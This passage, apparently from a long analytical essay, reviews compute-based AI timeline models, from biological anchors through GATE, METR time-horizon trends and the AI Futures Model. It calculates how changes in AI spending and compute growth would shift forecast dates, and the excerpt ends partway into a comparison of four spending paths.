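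A tenfold change in spending shifts the forecast date by less when everything else improves faster. *Takeoff speeds update*, a 2025 reanalysis of a later model, uses Epoch AI's estimates that training compute grows four- to fivefold a year and that algorithms become about three times as efficient. Together, these increase effective compute about 12-fold a year. At that rate, a tenfold change in spending shifts the date by only 11 months.

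An error in the growth rate of spending affects the date more because it accumulates. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament expected spending on the largest training run to double every 8.4 years. Changing that rate alone in the example moves the crossing from early 2041 to late 2047. Hadshar put all the superforecasters' relevant inputs into Cotra's full model and got a median of about 2090. Spending growth was the biggest single reason for the difference from Cotra's own median. The superforecasters themselves put the chance of transformative AI by 2070 at less than 4%, while the probability from Cotra's model with their inputs was about 35%.

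### Estimating the requirement without a brain

Epoch AI's Direct Approach (Barnett and Besiroglu, 2023) keeps Cotra's comparison but estimates the compute required from scaling laws instead of the brain. Scaling laws are formulas that relate a language model's error to its size and training data. The approach starts from the idea that if experts cannot tell an AI's scientific papers from those of human scientists, the AI must be at least as competent as the scientists.

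The scaling law gives the error that remains after a given amount of training. This error determines how much each token (a word or part of a word) helps a judge tell the AI's text from a person's. If the error falls tenfold, the judge has to read ten times as much text. A person needs more text than an ideal statistical judge, by a factor that Epoch AI's staff guessed to be about 53. A typical scientific paper has about 5,600 tokens, so an AI could fool a human reader for the length of a paper if an ideal judge needed about 105 tokens to identify it. The scaling law then gives the training compute needed to reach that level.

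Epoch AI estimates that training a model to automate research by closely imitating text would take less than about 10³⁵ FLOP with 2022 algorithms, a million times less than the evolution anchor. This is a soft upper bound, because other ways to automate research may need less compute. To get a central estimate, Epoch AI multiplied the distance between the requirements and 10²⁵ FLOP by 5/7. If the scaling applies to the exponent, as seems intended, 10³⁵ becomes about 10³². That judgment lowers the requirement by a factor of about 1,000, equal to almost three years of 12-fold annual growth.

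*XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* reports that an early version of the Direct Approach model had a median of 2036 for transformative AI and a 70% chance by 2050. In October 2023 Epoch AI raised the assumed growth in training spending from 34–91% a year to 146–246% a year by switching from the trend for only the very largest training runs to the trend for all significant ones. It also raised algorithmic progress slightly. The later version has a median of 2029 and a 57% chance by 2030. Most of the seven-year shift probably comes from the change in spending growth, although Epoch AI also made some technical changes to the model. The forecast date can therefore depend as much on which past training runs are counted as on views about intelligence.

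### The Full Takeoff Model

Cotra's model assumes that algorithms and prices improve at fixed rates, regardless of what AI can do. Tom Davidson, who also worked for Open Philanthropy, replaced this assumption in the Full Takeoff Model, which he describes in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023). In his model, progress in hardware and software depends on how much people spend on research, and AI systems take over some of that research before they can do everything.

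Davidson's target is AI that can readily perform all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. His best guess for the requirement is 10³⁶ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. He thinks AI that can do 20% of these tasks, weighted by their economic value, needs 10,000 times less, or about 10³² FLOP, and he interpolates between the two. As effective compute rises through this range, a loop develops:

1. AI systems can do more of the economy's work, so companies and investors see how much AI is worth and spend more on training runs, chips and research.
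2. AI systems also do some of the research on chips and algorithms.
3. Chips and algorithms improve faster, which increases effective compute and lets AI systems do still more tasks.

Davidson estimated that AI able to do 20% of cognitive tasks could add about $10 trillion a year to world output. In 2023 the world spent only about $100 billion on hardware research and $20 billion on AI software research, so spending had a lot of room to rise. He also estimated that automating 20% of the cognitive tasks in AI research would speed it up by a factor of about 1.3, and automating 40% by about 1.8. METR's figures for the speed-up inside Anthropic imply that AI's own contribution had reached a factor of about 1.7 by October 2026. If the two measures are comparable, which is uncertain, AI was automating a little under 40% of the research by then.

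Davidson's original model gave 2040 as the central date for full automation. According to Epoch AI, it gives 2053, 13 years later, when the effects of partial automation are switched off. A spending path such as Aschenbrenner's already assumes that investors respond to AI's growing usefulness, so entering it in Davidson's model and also letting the model raise spending would count the same response twice.

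The compute requirement also affects how much warning there is. With a median requirement of 10³⁶ FLOP, Davidson gave a 50% chance that AI would go from being able to do 20% of cognitive tasks to all of them in under three years. With a median of 10³¹, he gave a 70% chance. If the requirement is low, AI systems reach the 20% level while leading developers can still grow quickly by taking a larger share of the world's chips.

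### GATE and the $25 trillion optimum

The Full Takeoff Model has rules for how spending reacts to progress, while Epoch AI's GATE (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous) calculates how much investment would be best. In GATE, a hypothetical social planner divides the world's output each year between consumption, ordinary capital, AI chips, and research on hardware and software, and divides the available compute between training models and running them. The planner chooses the path that gives people the most valuable consumption over time, with later consumption counting for less. This works much like a single investor with perfect foresight who owns everything.

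The technical paper *GATE* (2025) links compute to capability in nearly the same way as Davidson. It sets a compute requirement for automating all tasks and a gap below that requirement, measured in orders of magnitude. Below the gap, extra compute automates no new tasks. Within the gap, the share of tasks AI can do rises by the same amount with each order of magnitude of compute. For example, if AI can do 10% of tasks at the bottom of the gap and the gap is four orders of magnitude wide, it can do 55% with compute two orders of magnitude into the gap.

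GATE also includes reasons not to expand too fast. Each chip costs more when chips are built faster, research gets harder as the easy ideas run out, and the tasks AI cannot do limit the rest of the economy.

With the default settings, GATE's planner invests $25 trillion in AI in 2025, or 24% of world output, which is about 50 times the rough estimate of actual AI investment that year from the section on choosing a path. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) explains that the planner invests so much because workers around the world earn about $50 trillion a year, and owners of AI could capture much of that value once AI automated all the workers' tasks. If $25 trillion brought full automation forward by a year, it could pay for itself.

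Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), which announced the model, lists the immediate jump to about 20% of world output among the model's unrealistic predictions. One cause is that GATE assumes software can replace people in every task, though many jobs would need robots. Epoch AI recommends reading the results as a qualitative description of how AI might develop.

Edelman and Ho call the $25 trillion figure dubious in Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*. Real investors expand in steps, and GATE does not explicitly model the time it takes to complete projects in sequence, such as building a new chip factory before the data centers that need its chips.

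Potlogea and Ho tried to close the gap between the model and actual investment by making the model less optimistic. In one version, companies capture only part of the benefit of their research, which barely changed the model's investment for 2025. In another, investors also give a 50% chance that AI can never automate more than 30% of tasks, which lowered optimal investment to about 15% of world output, still roughly $16 trillion. Potlogea and Ho could not identify the main reason for the gap. They considered it some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, to be weighed against the harm AI might do.

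I think this conclusion gives the model too much credit. GATE's default settings also have the world economy growing 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho themselves consider extremely unlikely, and the planner invests so much in 2025 because it foresees that growth. If the growth forecast is wrong, most of the reason for the investment disappears. GATE's investment figure is useful as an estimate of how much investment could be worthwhile if full automation were certain to be possible, and for showing how little that amount falls when some common objections are taken into account, but it should not be used as a spending path.

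### How the dates moved

The four models started with different dates, and new data or new judgments made three of those dates earlier.

| Model | Event | First date | Later date | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors, 2020 | Transformative AI | 2050 | 2040 (in 2022) | Lower bar for what counts, shorter training horizons, fast progress |
| Direct Approach, 2023 | Transformative AI | 2036 | 2029 | Mostly faster growth in spending |
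| Full Takeoff Model, 2023 | AI that can do all cognitive tasks | 2040 | Late 2034, then late 2028 | Faster inputs, then a lower requirement as well |
| GATE, 2025 | Full automation | 2034 | – | – |

The 2040 date for biological anchors is Cotra's personal median, not a direct recalculation. *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022) gives a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2030 and 60% by 2050.

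*Takeoff speeds update* makes two changes to Davidson's model, which originally put full automation in 2040. Raising the growth of effective compute from 2.5-fold to about 12-fold a year moves that date to late 2034. Lowering the compute requirement to about 2 × 10³² FLOP, with the old growth rate, moves it to 2032. The two changes together give late 2028, though the update's range is 2026 to 2035. The update also assumes that compute growth slows from 2025, because otherwise each frontier company would have to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on training alone soon after 2030.

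The 2034 date for GATE comes from the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), which used GATE's median parameters. GATE gives a later date than the updated version of Davidson's model, even though GATE's planner invests trillions immediately. The models differ in too many ways for a clean comparison, but this suggests that the compute requirement and the returns to research affect the date more than the amount of money does.

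Cotra's example can also be rerun with measured figures. Grok 4 used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in mid-2025, and threefold yearly efficiency gains since 2020 would make that about 1.2 × 10²⁹ effective FLOP, eight times as much as in the worked example. If effective compute then grew 12-fold a year, it would reach 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP in mid-2030. If training compute grows only 1.9-fold a year from 2027, the same rate as the world's compute stock on the central path, effective compute would reach that level at about the end of 2031.

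### The requirement could be wrong by orders of magnitude

Cotra's lifetime and evolution anchors differ by a factor of 10¹³, or 33 years at the growth rate in the worked example. Nobody has shown that training an AI resembles either growing up or evolving, and critics say someone who wants a particular date can get it by adjusting the weights on the anchors.

There are several replies. Cotra's weights were an attempt to express this uncertainty, and a forecast that states no compute requirement has the same problem less visibly. Faster growth also reduces the effect of a given error on the date, since compute grows by a factor of 10¹³ in only 12 years at 12-fold annual growth. Some of the anchors can also be tested already. By the calculation above, Grok 4 used about ten times the lifetime anchor's median requirement without transforming the world, so a forecaster using Cotra's weights today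 should move the lifetime anchor's 5% to the higher anchors.

The best reply is to use evidence from AI systems themselves. *Takeoff speeds update* estimates that AI systems from 2024, with about 10²⁷ effective FLOP, could automate about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research. Davidson estimates that going from 1% to 100% takes six orders of magnitude more effective FLOP, and the update uses this to reach its requirement of 2 × 10³². Starting from 1% instead of 2.5% gives 5 × 10³², so the starting percentage does not matter much. The estimate of six orders of magnitude matters much more, and it rests partly on how animals' behavior varies with brain size, so biology still affects the answer.

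### One training run no longer captures what matters

Cotra's budget is the cost of a single training run. That was a good summary of AI progress in 2020, but developers now spend most of their research compute on experiments, and models can solve harder problems when they use more compute to reason about them. The time needed to move data between chips could also severely limit training runs beyond about 10²⁸ to 10³¹ FLOP, according to a finding by Erdil and Schneider-Joseph that *GATE* cites. If so, meeting a requirement like 10³⁴ FLOP would also take better algorithms or more reasoning.

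The later models handle some of this. Davidson's includes spending on research, and GATE has a rule for converting between compute used to train a model and compute used to run it. If running a model with 100 times as much compute is worth a tenfold increase in training, then running it with 10,000 times as much is worth a hundredfold increase. GATE also distinguishes hardware from software, which matters when spending slows. As the economist Ben Golub notes in a review of the model, better software improves every chip already running, while better chips help only those who buy them.

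They still reduce all progress to a single number. *GATE* acknowledges that more efficient ways to do familiar tasks and breakthroughs that make new tasks possible both count as effective compute. It leaves out data, which could make its dates too early. It also has one planner instead of competing companies, so it cannot show a company rushing because a rival is ahead.

A spending forecast can partly correct for this by using the developer's total research compute instead of the cost of its largest training run. Both grow at the same rate if the largest run's share of research compute stays constant. If experiments take a growing share, a forecast based on the largest run will miss some of the progress that the spending produces.

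### What these models are still good for

I would not use any of these models to choose a date. They are more reliable for calculating how much a change in spending would shift the date, because the shift depends on the growth rate of effective compute and not on the compute required. In the worked example, a tenfold cut in spending delays the crossing by 2.6 years whether the requirement is 10³² or 10³⁴, as long as spending stays below its limit and the growth rate is steady.

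The models are also useful for checking whether a forecaster's assumptions are consistent. Suppose a forecaster believes that transformative AI needs 10³⁴ effective FLOP and will arrive at the start of 2028. Effective compute would have to grow about 93-fold a year from Grok 4's 1.2 × 10²⁹ in mid-2025. If training compute grows fivefold a year, algorithms would have to improve almost 19-fold a year, compared with about threefold in Epoch AI's estimate. To be consistent, the forecaster would have to lower the compute requirement, choose a later date or argue that AI systems will speed up research that much.

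Forecasters still compare required compute with a budget, even when they do not derive the requirement from the human brain. The AI Futures Project considers benchmark trends better evidence about the requirement than the brain, and Lifland and colleagues use measured time horizons to set the effective compute that the Automated Coder needs.

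## Deriving a date from benchmark trends and compute growth

A forecaster can measure what AI systems do now, extend the trend to the level a milestone needs, and read off the date, without estimating a compute requirement from the brain. Extending the trend over time assumes that its causes will keep growing at the same rate. Compute is one of those causes and its growth will probably slow, so the forecaster also has to estimate how much of the trend compute explains.

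### METR's time horizon

METR pays skilled professionals to attempt software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, and records how long the successful attempts take. AI systems then attempt each task, usually six times. METR fits a curve that gives an AI system's chance of success at each task length. The system's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

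When AI agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than a person would. The human times used to measure time horizons come from people with little background on the task, like a new hire, so an eight-hour horizon does not mean an AI system can do a day of an experienced employee's work.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Later estimates of the doubling time are shorter.

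| Period | Doubling time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025 | 7 months | *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* |
| 2024 | 6 months | ryan_greenblatt |
| January to August 2025 | 4.4 months | ryan_greenblatt |
| Recent trend, as of early 2026 | 3.6 months | *METR Time Horizons* |
| Recent trend, as of November 2026 | 3.6 months | Kinniment and colleagues |

The figures for 2024 and 2025 come from ryan_greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025). *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, gives the early 2026 rate as tenfold growth per year, or a doubling every 3.6 months.

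*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest measurement, with horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. A working month is about 167 hours, which is 2.6 doublings longer. AI systems would reach one-month tasks around September 2027 if horizons double every 3.6 months, or around June 2028 at the old rate of seven months.

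### How far to trust the trend

The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more reliable than the horizons. METR treats its human completion times as exact. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis with the uncertainty included, and the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error in the completion times as large as the usual difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3, or 1.2 doublings, which would shift a forecast date by a little over four months at the current rate. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given its harder tasks to stronger professionals, which could also change the doubling time.

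A tenfold increase in the length of tasks AI can complete does not always reflect the same gain in ability. Fithian (2026) analyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. Tasks that take people 2 minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes, while outside that range difficulty rises steadily with length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This difference cannot explain the recent fast growth, because leading models had already reached time horizons of about an hour by March 2025.

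Forecasters should also avoid joining measurements from different sets of tasks. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year. A month later METR estimated 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and Cotra concluded in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the guess had been much too low. The 27 hours measured in November, on different tasks, is close to that guess. Growth from 12 hours to 27 in nine months would be a doubling every 7.7 months, less than half as fast as METR's trend. But the 12-hour figure had a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, and METR considered anything above 16 hours unreliable on the old tasks, so this comparison is very weak evidence.

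The more serious problem is that METR's tasks are cleaner than real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons inferred from benchmark scores with what OpenAI and Google report about AI use by their own staff. At 80% success, the inferred horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 18 months at the current rate. Adding 18 months to a forecast date would correct for this only if real-world horizons grew as fast as measured ones. Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend implies, which would make the delay longer.

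METR's November update included some work that computers cannot grade automatically. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), AI systems designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful, and the systems did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results matter most for a milestone like the Superhuman AI Researcher, which requires good judgment about what to study. METR's tasks are a closer match for the Automated Coder.

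### Why horizon growth might follow compute growth

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) derives the rule that if the growth rate of compute halves, the growth rate of the time horizon halves too.

1. The time horizon depends on effective compute, *A* × *C*, where *C* is training compute and *A* is the efficiency of the algorithms.
2. Researchers improve algorithms by running experiments, which take experiment compute *E*. The yearly improvement in *A* is proportional to *A*^(1−*β*) × *E*^*λ*. The number *λ* sets how much additional experiment compute helps, and *β* sets how quickly new ideas become harder to find.
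3. Dividing by *A* gives the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, which is proportional to *E*^*λ* ÷ *A*^*β*. If algorithms improve too fast, *A*^*β* outgrows *E*^*λ* and progress slows down again. If they improve too slowly, the reverse happens. The growth rate therefore settles at *λ*/*β* times the growth rate of experiment compute, and at recent growth rates it gets halfway there within months.
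4. Suppose training and experiments keep constant shares of a developer's research compute. Then *C* and *E* grow at the same rate, and effective compute grows 1 + *λ*/*β* times as fast as research compute.
5. From 2019 to 2025 the time horizon and research compute both grew at roughly constant rates. For both to be true, a 1% increase in effective compute must always have lengthened the horizon by the same percentage.

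Together these steps give the proportionality law:

> growth rate of time horizon = *c* × growth rate of research compute

The growth rates are logarithmic, like the orders of magnitude used earlier, so half of fivefold growth is 2.2-fold growth. Whitfill and colleagues estimated *c* from OpenAI's record, reconstructing its research spending from 2018 to 2025 with tax filings and Epoch AI's data. Compute and time horizon grew at nearly the same rate, so *c* is about 1, meaning the horizon doubles about as often as research compute does.

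A horizon that doubles every seven months grows 3.3-fold a year. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithms became about 3.5 times as efficient each year, which, combined with growth in training compute, means effective compute grew about 11-fold a year. The horizon therefore rose roughly with the square root of effective compute, so a model trained with ten times as much compute and the same algorithms would have a horizon about three times as long.

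Step 2 assumes that only experiment compute limits algorithmic progress, which leaves out researchers' labor and rules out software-only acceleration. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues add human labor to the formula. If labor and compute matter equally and had been growing equally fast, halving only compute growth slows the horizon's growth to about 63% of its old rate. Its doubling time rises from 7 months to 11, compared with 14 if only compute matters.

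### The test on Llama and Qwen

Step 5 implies that, for models trained with the same algorithms, the logarithm of the horizon is a linear function of the logarithm of training compute. Whitfill and colleagues checked this with two families of open models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Each family contains models of several sizes trained in nearly the same way. They estimated most models' horizons from scores on other benchmarks, but ran the Llama models on METR's tasks, with less care than METR usually takes.

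This gave 30 data points covering about four orders of magnitude of training compute. Whitfill and colleagues fitted a separate starting level for each combination of family and benchmark, but a single slope for all. The shared slope explained about 91% of the variation that the starting levels did not (R² = 0.906).

The largest models fell somewhat below the line. One possible reason is that Meta trained all its Llama 3.1 models on the same text, so the larger ones had more parameters but no more data, which is an inefficient way to use compute. When Whitfill and colleagues adjusted for this by calculating the least compute that could have reached each model's training error, the R² rose to 0.949.

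They do not consider this decisive. Two families are a small sample, and some of the leveling off may be real. If so, each further increase in compute lengthens the horizon by less, and the law is too optimistic even when compute grows steadily. The test also covers only half of the derivation. All the models in a family share the same algorithms, so the comparison provides no evidence about whether algorithmic progress follows experiment compute, which is the part of the law that matters most when AI systems start to do research.

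### The forecast under OpenAI's spending projection

Whitfill and colleagues applied the law to OpenAI's 2025 projection of its compute spending. They assumed that compute per dollar would keep improving at its 2018–2025 rate and that after 2030 compute would grow as fast as it did in the projection's last year. On this path, compute follows its old trend until about 2028 and then grows more slowly.

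| Milestone | If the old trend continues | With OpenAI's projected compute |
|---|---|---|
| One-month tasks at 50% reliability | 2029 | 2033 |
| One-month tasks at 80% reliability | – | 7 years later than the trend |

GPT-5's time horizon in August 2025 was 6.2 doublings short of one month, so at seven months per doubling the trend reaches one month in March 2029. The delay from slower compute growth is longer at 80% reliability because a model's 80% horizon is always shorter than its 50% horizon, so more of the remaining doublings have to happen after compute growth slows.

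These dates are now too late, even if the law is right. The projection has compute slowing only from about 2028, and at the rate METR measured in November 2026, AI systems would reach one-month tasks before then. OpenAI's plans have also changed. The law is still useful because it works with any compute path, and Whitfill and colleagues offer a web app that converts a path in dollars or FLOP into a path for the horizon.

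### Testing the law against 2026

If the horizon now doubles every 3.6 months instead of every 7, its exponential growth rate is 1.9 times as high. The law then implies that the growth rate of research compute has risen by the same factor, from 3.3-fold a year to about 10-fold. Epoch AI's estimates of developers' total compute and OpenAI's spending plan for 2026 do not show a speedup of that size.

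| Compute | Growth per year | Horizon doubling time implied by the law |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, research compute, 2018–2025 | 3.3× | 7.0 months |
| Five leading developers, 2025 | 4.2× | 5.8 months |
| OpenAI, 2025 | 4.5× | 5.5 months |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 5.7× | 4.8 months |
| OpenAI, planned spending, 2026 | 3.0× | 7.6 months |
| Needed for METR's current trend | 10× | 3.6 months |

Compute growth sped up in 2025, and the effect would show in models released in 2026, because developers need time to turn new chips into better models. Growth at OpenAI's 2025 rate would explain about 30% of the acceleration in the horizon, and growth at Anthropic's rate about half. The true share is probably lower, since the table counts all compute and OpenAI used a smaller part of it for research in 2025 than in 2024. In 2026 OpenAI's spending grew no faster than its historical compute trend, and higher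 rental prices meant each dollar bought less compute.

Changes in METR's tasks could explain some of the rest. In January, METR (2026) replaced its set of 170 tasks with one of 228 and raised the number of long tasks from 14 to 31. The doubling time for the whole period stayed at 196 days, although METR reused old estimates for models from before 2023, but the trend for recent models was faster on the new tasks than on the old ones. METR added much longer tasks in November. A cruder estimate based only on the horizons of about an hour in March 2025 and 27 hours in November 2026 gives a doubling every 4.2 months. At that rate, research compute would have had to grow about 7-fold a year, still much faster than any of the developers' totals.

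METR's finding that training compute does not explain the faster progress inside Anthropic supports the same conclusion, although it is based on test scores rather than time horizons. The measured speed-up depends on how METR estimates the difficulty of the tests. According to 凤凰网, other assumptions gave rates from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier one, and at 1.1 there would be almost no speed-up to explain. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations.

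The law most likely failed in 2026 because it assumes that compute alone limits algorithmic progress. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Tom Davidson argues that additional research labor from AI has already roughly doubled the pace of progress without running into a shortage of compute. He takes this as evidence against the strongest claims about compute bottlenecks, though he thinks compute could become a limit later. He also attributes part of the speed-up to progress having become easier, for example through reinforcement learning. *METR Time Horizons* gives a similar explanation and predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of compute spending and developers can no longer scale it up so quickly. METR's November trend shows no such slowdown yet.

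A forecaster can still use the law by re-estimating *c*. If OpenAI's compute grows 4.5-fold a year and the horizon 10-fold, *c* is about 1.5 instead of 1. But *c* is supposed to be constant. If it rose because AI systems do more of the research, it will probably keep rising, and a forecast that holds it at 1.5 will give dates that are too late.

### How the AI Futures Model uses compute

The AI Futures Model, which the AI Futures Project released in December 2025, drops the assumption that only compute limits research. It combines a capability trend with a simulation of how AI speeds up AI research, and it has three stages: AI systems learn to do all the coding, then match the best human researchers, then improve themselves. Compute enters in two places:

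1. **Training compute** raises effective compute, which determines how well AI systems code and how good their research taste is. Research taste is skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from them.
2. **Experiment compute** limits how many experiments a company can run. Human programmers and AI agents write the code for them, and research taste determines how much the company learns from each one. The results raise software efficiency, which increases effective compute.

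The first version of the model estimated the effective compute that an Automated Coder needs by extending METR's time-horizon trend to a horizon that each forecaster chose. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* gives three reasons not to extend the trend as a simple exponential. Compute and other inputs will eventually grow more slowly, which bends the trend down, while AI's contribution to research bends it up. Each doubling of the horizon may also become easier than the last, since an AI system that outperforms people on tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon.

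The model represents a compute slowdown through its preset paths for compute and human labor, which grow more slowly in later years, as the AI Futures Project confirmed in a reply to a reader. Slower growth in training compute directly reduces the growth of effective compute. Slower growth in experiment compute also slows software progress, because companies run fewer experiments. Unlike in the proportionality law, better AI coders and better research taste can make up for part of the loss. Further improvements in coding help less and less, though, because a company with plenty of automated programmers still has to wait for chips to run their experiments.

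Software supplies most of the progress toward AGI in most of the model's runs, and a simple calculation shows how. If training compute grows fivefold a year and algorithms improve threefold, software accounts for about 41% of the growth in effective compute, measured in orders of magnitude. If compute growth slows to 1.9-fold a year, as on the central path, software's share rises to 63%. If AI also doubles the pace of software progress, the share rises to 77%. Software's share therefore grows when spending slows and when AI gets better at research, and the model's forecast includes both.

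### What changed the dates

The model's developers have revised their forecasts several times, and they usually state their reasons. The table gives median dates.

| Forecast made in | Daniel Kokotajlo | Eli Lifland | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated Coder, late 2029 | Automated Coder, mid-2032 | Better modeling of AI's contribution to research |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder, mid-2028 | Automated Coder, mid-2030 | Faster horizon growth, stronger models |
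| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher, around the start of 2029 | – | New ways to set the requirement, with little change in dates |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher, 2027 | Superhuman AI Researcher, 2027 | METR's study of Anthropic |

**The December 2025 forecast moved later mostly because the modeling changed.** The new model put full coding automation three to five years later than the one behind AI 2027. The group attributed this mainly to a better treatment of how AI speeds up research before it can do all the coding, which it said mattered more than new evidence. Compute made little difference to the revision. With Lifland's settings the model gave late 2030, which he moved to mid-2032 because of possible mistakes in the model and shortages of training data. He gave a 10% chance of an Automated Coder by mid-2027 and a 10% chance that it would arrive after 2085.

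In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (February 2026) gave slower compute growth as a reason to expect later dates. They found that progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that pace, the scenario's takeoff, the step from full coding automation to superintelligence, would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. Before counting AI's own contribution to progress, they expected a slower pace than this because growth in training compute and human labor would fall.

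**The April 2026 revision came from evidence about capabilities.** The reasons given in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) include METR's new tasks, results for newly tested models and faster doubling times, and none concern spending or compute. Kokotajlo shortened the estimated doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the horizon that an Automated Coder needs, at 80% reliability, from three years of work to one. On a simple exponential trend, ten doublings take 55 months at the old rate and 40 at the new one, and the lower requirement saves another 1.6 doublings, or about six months. The total saving of about 21 months is more than enough to explain why Kokotajlo's date moved a year and a half earlier.

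By August the group had added two other ways of setting the requirement: AI companies' revenue, and coding uplift, which is how many times faster programmers work with AI. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2×, that the amount above 1× doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to 20×. The amount above 1× must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date around May 2028. This calculation does not include compute, which affects the date only in the full model, where compute growth influences how fast uplift increases.

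The November revision came mainly from METR's study of Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was speeding up progress to 1.7 times the rate it would otherwise have. In August, even Kokotajlo's settings had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. The group then estimated in several ways when the Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive.

| Method | Date for the Superhuman AI Researcher |
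|---|---|
| The AI Futures Model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7× speed-up | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent growth in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extending the speed-up that Anthropic's staff report | Mid-2028 |

The February date deserves the least weight. It comes from the few runs in which progress was already unusually fast, so it depends heavily on METR's estimate being right. When the group also required the runs to match a speed-up of only 1.2× in May, the dates became later. The other methods are not fully independent, since most rely on data from Anthropic, including what its employees say about their own productivity.

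None of the four revisions came from a change in projected spending. As of August, the group had not updated the model's compute series since December 2025, although Brendan Halstead, one of the forecasters, had come to expect more capex than the series assumed. TrendForce's forecast of cloud companies' capex for 2026 rose by about a third between November 2025 and May 2026. Even if that had raised the leading developer's training compute by a third, effective compute growing 12-fold a year would have reached any given level only about six weeks sooner, so updating the series would have changed the dates far less than METR's findings did.

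## Calculating the effect of a shortfall or an overshoot

In 2026 a forecaster could ignore the gap between expected and actual spending with little loss of accuracy, because it was small compared with the speed-up in AI research. A larger gap could matter a great deal. If companies halved their spending after 2027, AI systems that can do year-long tasks might arrive three months or two years later. The length of the delay depends mostly on how well research labor, human or AI, can substitute for compute.

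### The delay for one milestone

A forecaster can estimate the time to a milestone from four numbers:

> months to milestone = *n* × *d* ÷ (1 − *s* + *s* × *r*)

Here *n* is the number of doublings of the time horizon still needed, and *d* is the current doubling time in months. The ratio *r* is the growth rate of compute after the change divided by the rate before it, and *s* is the share of current progress that depends on compute growth. When *s* = 1, the formula is the proportionality law.

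Kinniment and colleagues measured a 27-hour horizon. Reaching one working month (167 hours) from there takes 2.6 doublings, and reaching one working year (2,000 hours) takes 6.2. Suppose the leading developers' compute growth falls from fourfold to twofold a year. Their compute would then take two years to quadruple instead of one, so *r* is one half.

| Compute growth | Share of progress that depends on it | Horizon doubling time | One working month | One working year |
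|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourfold | any | 3.6 months | 9.5 months | 22 months |
| Twofold | 50% | 4.8 months | 12.6 months | 30 months |
| Twofold | 90% | 6.5 months | 17 months | 41 months |
| Twofold | 100% | 7.2 months | 19 months | 45 months |

The 90% row uses the version of the law in which Whitfill and colleagues include human labor. Using estimates for OpenAI, where staff grew 1.6-fold a year, they calculate that halving compute growth would slow the horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%. They point out that the same investment pays for chips and salaries. If hiring slows along with compute, the full 50% applies.

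The 50% row fits the more recent evidence from METR's study of Anthropic. If compute growth accounted for all the progress before the 1.9-fold speed-up and none of the speed-up itself, it now accounts for 1 ÷ 1.9, or about 53%, of progress. METR's interval for the speed-up, 1.5 to 2.8, gives a range of 36% to 67%. These shares are probably a little low, because AI agents run on chips too, so a company whose compute grows more slowly can add fewer agents.

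Errors in the starting point also shift forecast dates by more when growth is slower. ErnestScribbler found that counting people's failed attempts at METR's tasks would raise the measured horizons by 28% to 47%, or about half a doubling. That would bring every date forward by one to two months at the current pace, and by up to four months if the horizon doubles every 7.2 months.

### One forecast under four spending paths

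Real spending paths change compute growth by a different amount each year, so the forecaster has to apply the formula year by year. The four paths below all start from $1.5 trillion of spending by the nine cloud companies in 2027. On the trend path, spending then grows 41% a year, the average since 2020, as on the high path used earlier. On the faster path, it grows 70% a year, roughly the rate of 2025. On the other two paths, spending after 2027 either stays flat or falls by half and stays there.

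The stock formula gives the world's compute stock, assuming that the stock triples in 2026, a dollar buys 30% more compute each year, and nobody retires any chips.

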